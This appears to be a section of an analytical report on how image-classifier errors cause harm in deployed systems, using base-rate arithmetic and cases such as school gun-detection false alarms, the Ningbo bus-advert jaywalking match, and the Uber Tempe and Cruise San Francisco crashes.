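### Cheap attacks and missing reports

Attackers may also move beyond crude methods, since altering another image takes almost no extra work once someone has written the software for an attack. But crude alterations are just as easy to automate. In the largest advertising campaign that Yuan and colleagues found, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of one picture.

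Skilled people can also evade a detector with little effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of how much work an attack takes.

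Automated attacks are also harder against working systems than in the laboratory. Facebook's spam detection, another of the team's case studies, has several layers, and the first ones block attackers who send many attempts. The system also responds after a delay, and its response depends on more than one layer, so it is hard for an attacker to learn which change helped.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a successful attack can easily go unnoticed. If a filter confidently accepts an altered image and nobody complains, no incident database will record it. Apruzzese's phishing sample has the same gap, since its 9,000 pages were all ones the detector was unsure about, which excludes any page that fooled it completely. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

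Yuan's search is less affected by this problem because it covered images that the filters had missed. It is the best evidence in this section that attackers prefer crude methods, but it looked at only one kind of advertising in 2018. Someone trying to defeat a military system or a bank's identity check would have more to gain from a subtle attack, and both the attacker and the victim would have reasons to keep it secret.

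## How often do unprovoked failures cause harm in deployed systems?

Most cameras are never targeted by an attacker, but nearly all record people half hidden behind cars, faces on posters, and objects that look like something else. Whether a classifier's mistakes on such scenes cause harm depends on much more than its accuracy.

### From an error to harm

A rough estimate of the harm a system does in a day multiplies five numbers:

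harm = images × prevalence of hard images × error rate on them × share of errors that nobody catches × cost of an uncaught error.

Two hypothetical systems show how differently these can combine. One sorts holiday photographs, and its hard images are depictions, such as statues. The other detects pedestrians for a fleet of cars, and its hard cases are partly hidden people.

| | Photo search | Cars |
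| --- | --- | --- |
| Images or encounters per day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that are hard | 1% | 30% |
| Error rate on the hard ones | 30% | 1% |
| Errors per day | 3,000 | 30 |
| Share of errors not caught | 100% | 1% |
| Uncaught errors per day | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Cost of each | a moment's annoyance | an injury or death |

The cars make a hundredth as many errors and catch nearly all of them, but they still do far more harm.

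The 1% figure for uncaught errors holds only if the backup, such as a second sensor, rarely fails at the same time as the camera. If a parked van blocks the view of both, the backup may miss half of the people the camera misses. There would then be 15 uncaught errors a day instead of one every three days. A human checker who looks at the same blurred picture as the software may also miss the same errors.

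### Rare events and millions of frames

A tiny error rate can still produce many false alarms if a system checks enough images. Suppose a school district has 1,000 cameras and software that checks one frame per second from each for guns. That makes

1,000 × 86,400 = 86.4 million frames a day.

If the software raises a false alarm on one frame in a million, staff get about 86 false alarms a day. If someone also shows a real gun to a camera once a month and the software never misses it, only about one alarm in 2,600 is real, although the software is right about 99.9999% of frames. To reduce false alarms to one a month, the software could be wrong on only one frame in 2.6 billion.

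This calculation treats each frame as a separate alarm. But an object that fools the software in one frame will probably fool it in the next, so several wrong frames may produce only one alarm. Developers can require several suspicious frames in a row, which removes momentary errors, but an umbrella that someone carries past the camera for ten seconds could still cause a false alarm. They can also require stronger evidence before the software raises an alarm, but it will then miss more real guns.

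### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from the company Omnilert to detect guns in images from their existing cameras. The software covers 9,500 cameras, according to a report by the state's inspector general for education cited in The Baltimore Banner. The district says the number is more than 7,000, according to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?* When the software flags an object, Omnilert's staff review the image before passing it to the schools, where safety staff decide whether to call the police.

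The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of flagged objects. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. Out of every 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four warranted a call to the police.

The Banner reports that staff received thousands of alerts. If that means at least 2,000, and the 96% applies to the whole period, the software flagged at least 50,000 objects in two years, or about 70 a day. That is close to the number in the invented example, although the district has several times as many cameras.

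A lawsuit against Omnilert and the county claims that over 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the inspector general's figures don't quite show this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or other objects that deserved a closer look. The figures also don't show how many real guns the software missed.

On 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who was eating crisps with friends after football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline:

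| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School safety staff and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Police drew their guns on the student. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, he and three friends allege that officers also made them kneel, handcuffed them and searched them.

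The software made the first mistake, and Omnilert's reviewers passed it on. The school's check caught the error within two minutes, but the harm came because the result went unnoticed. Fifteen people had received the alert. The principal opened it on a phone and enlarged the picture, which the inspector general found could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message.

According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. If other alerts had similar scores, those scores can't have been accurate probabilities, since fewer than one alert in 100 needed the police. One possible reason is that developers train such software on pictures in which guns are common. If half of the objects in the training set are guns, a score of 90% means that a gun is nine times as likely as a harmless object to produce that picture. If only one object in 100,000 in a real school is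 a gun, the probability that the same picture shows a gun is about 9 in 100,000.

It isn't clear that this was a case of occlusion. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, not simply to a blue packet. The hand was near the hip or pocket and held an unidentified item that "extended slightly beyond the fingers". So the fingers probably hid most of the packet, and the visible part may have looked about as much like a gun as a snack. But an Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting and other problems with the image, and there is no report of a test with the whole packet in view.

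### When the reviewer sees a gun too

At a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, software from another company, ZeroEyes, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the school went into lockdown. ZeroEyes employs analysts to check each detection before anyone contacts the school or the police, but Jacobs writes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that this extra layer apparently failed.

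In a message to parents, the principal warned against "pretending to have a weapon on a school campus", which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle. If so, the analyst and the software may have made the same mistake for the same reason. A reviewer who sees only the flagged picture is a weak check on errors that come from the picture itself. A teacher in the corridor could quickly have seen that the object was a clarinet.

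### The gun that no camera flagged

Omnilert's software was also running at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025, when a 17-year-old student killed a 16-year-old in the cafeteria, wounded another student and then shot himself. The software raised no alarm before the shooting. Musa reported for CNN that the district had spent about $1 million on the system.

The district and the company explained the failure differently. District officials told CNN that the gunman was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible. The company later told WPLN News that its software had not malfunctioned and "simply was not present" in the area. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) quotes a more precise explanation, that the location had cameras but the student didn't brandish the gun in view of any that were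 running gun detection.

These explanations involve different problems. A gun farther from the camera covers fewer pixels. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and the camera has a 90-degree view, a 20 cm pistol is about 19 pixels long at 10 metres but only about 6 at 30 metres. A better classifier might help a little with that. If the gun was in a pocket or bag, it was fully occluded and there was nothing to classify. If the nearest cameras weren't running the software, no classifier processed their images. Omnilert has since advised schools to switch on detection for every suitable camera, which fits the last explanation best.

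Even a correct alert might have come too late, because the student fired ten shots within 17 seconds. At Kenwood, people took a minute or two to review a single alert, so detection could have helped only if a camera had captured the gun before the shooting began.

A student wounded in the attack sued Omnilert in May 2026. According to Matthews, the student claims that the company didn't adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has yet ruled on these claims. Undark found little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented a shooting in a school or similar setting, although hundreds of school buildings are thought to use them.

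### A face on a bus

The clearest case of mistaking a depiction for the real thing happened in the Chinese city of Ningbo in November 2018. A camera system for catching jaywalkers photographed an advertisement on the side of a passing bus and recognised the face of Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric. A public screen then showed her face with text saying she had crossed at a red light, according to Tech in Asia's *Businesswoman in China caught ‘jaywalking’ because her face was on a bus* (2018).

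The system identified the face correctly but failed to recognise that it was part of a picture and that the person was not physically there. This would have counted as a success on a test that scores only correct names, just as "horse" counts as a correct label for a sculpture of a horse in ImageNet-R.

The mistake did Dong little harm, because she is famous and could easily show that she had been elsewhere. Tang (2018) reported for Caixin Global that police admitted the error and said they had upgraded the system to avoid a repeat. Someone less well known might have found it harder to clear their name. Li writes in *Facial recognition snares China’s air con queen Dong Mingzhu for jaywalking* that these screens are meant to identify and shame people.

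A system that makes this mistake once is also likely to make it again, because a bus carries the same advertisement through the same junctions for weeks. But most faces in advertisements belong to models who may not be in the system's database, and a bus usually crosses on green, when the system may ignore faces. Nobody has published how often such matches occurred.

### A woman pushing a bicycle

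At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed how the car's software had labelled her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
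| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sequence of labels is weak evidence of how an image classifier would have coped, because the first label came from radar and all the others from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The car's cameras recorded the woman only in the last two seconds. The sequence does look like a failure to understand a compositional scene, since a person walking beside a bicycle is neither a cyclist nor an ordinary pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the software never labelled her a pedestrian because its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

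The changing labels did so much damage because each time the label changed, another part of the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. The system detected the object moving steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds, but kept losing the record of that movement. A system that kept the positions could have predicted a collision without identifying the object, and Uber later changed its software to keep them.

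The first detection came 5.6 seconds before impact, which left enough time to stop. The software was allowed to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, building up to that rate gradually. From 44 mph, such a stop takes about 42 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within those limits. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. After the pause, the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

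Other safeguards had failed or were missing. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone, until about a second before the crash. Uber had stopped using a second operator and switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

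Uber's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles, but the system still wasn't safe for someone crossing in the dark between crosswalks. Such a crossing wasn't extraordinary. On one day in June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians along a 500-foot stretch of the road, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent.

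Occlusion contributed in an unusual way. Just before the impact, the taxi's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its lidar sensors, leaving only a raised leg in view. The software therefore got her position wrong and classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision, but it was designed to pull over after a side impact, so it started moving again within a tenth of a second. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had mislabelled the edge, which also contributed.

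The software also recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently in the last two seconds before the taxi hit her. But Exponent concluded that this didn't cause the dragging, because the software responds to hitting any unidentified object as if it had hit a person. The taxi would have made the same manoeuvre if the software had classified her correctly but still got her position wrong.

Exponent says in its summary that the collision may not have been avoidable. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, draws a different conclusion from Exponent's own figures. When the pedestrian entered the taxi's lane, she was 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead and the taxi was doing 18.4 mph. Stopping from that speed takes 4 to 5 metres of hard braking, so the taxi had roughly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to start braking. Few people could react that fast, but a computer might. The taxi sent its first braking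 command half a second after she entered the lane.

Koopman's broader criticism is that the taxi behaved as if it had forgotten her. It had tracked her for more than 30 seconds, and one of its cameras recorded the other car hitting her. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout the dragging. A driver who had seen all this would have known that she was probably still there after she disappeared from view in front of the car. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't connect them with the pedestrian it had been tracking.

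### Hidden pedestrians and crash rates

Partly hidden people are far more common in traffic than partly hidden objects are in ImageNet. In *Pedestrian Detection* (2012), Dollár, Wojek and colleagues examined about ten hours of video from a car driving through a city. About 70% of the pedestrians were partly hidden in at least one frame, and 19% were partly hidden in every frame. The detectors of the time did badly on partly hidden pedestrians.

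The 70% is a share of people, not of images. Someone behind a parked car in one frame may be in full view half a second later, so a system that follows people over time has an easier task than a classifier that sees one frame. The 19% who never came fully into view are harder cases, as is anyone who steps out too late for the car to stop.

In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo said that the taxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. If that account is right, the classifier worked, and the problem was that the parked vehicle had hidden her. The US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough, given the school and the time of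 day. A car can reduce this risk without a better classifier by slowing down wherever a person could be hidden.

The best crash statistics for driverless cars suggest that such failures don't cause a high rate of injury. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared crash rates over the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The company has an interest in the result, and the human figures are estimates, but a reduction that large would be hard to explain if the cars often failed to detect partly hidden people.

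The figure applies to the whole car. Waymo's taxis also use lidar and radar, track objects over time and drive within areas the company has mapped. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the cameras alone misread a scene, or how safe a car relying only on cameras would be.

### What incident records leave out

Calculating a rate of incidents requires a record of how much the system was used. For Cruise, the crash was the first pedestrian injury involving one of the company's cars in over five million miles. But one event is too few to estimate the underlying risk with any precision. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one injury per million miles to one per 200 million.

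There is even less evidence about gun detection. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools use its software, and ZeroEyes operates in 43 American states, but Jacobs found that ZeroEyes had released little public data on accuracy or false alarms. Seminole County, which includes the school in Oviedo, pays $250,000 for the service and declined to say whether the service had ever stopped a real threat.

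Incident collections also depend on what journalists find interesting. The AI Incident Database lists 24 reports about the face on the Ningbo bus, a mistake that injured nobody. Baltimore County's thousands of alerts attracted almost no attention until one ended with drawn guns. Missed detections are even less visible, because if a student carries a gun past a camera and never uses it, nobody learns that the software failed.

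The cases that become public are mostly those in which every safeguard failed. Errors caught by a reviewer or second sensor never reach the news, so human and organisational mistakes look more important than they would in a random sample of classifier errors. It is also hard to assign a cause when every safeguard failed. The Tempe investigation had second-by-second data from the car and still found a chain of failures that included unstable labels, discarded positions, delayed braking and an inattentive operator. Most database entries contain only press reports, which seldom include the image the classifier received, let alone its scores for other labels.
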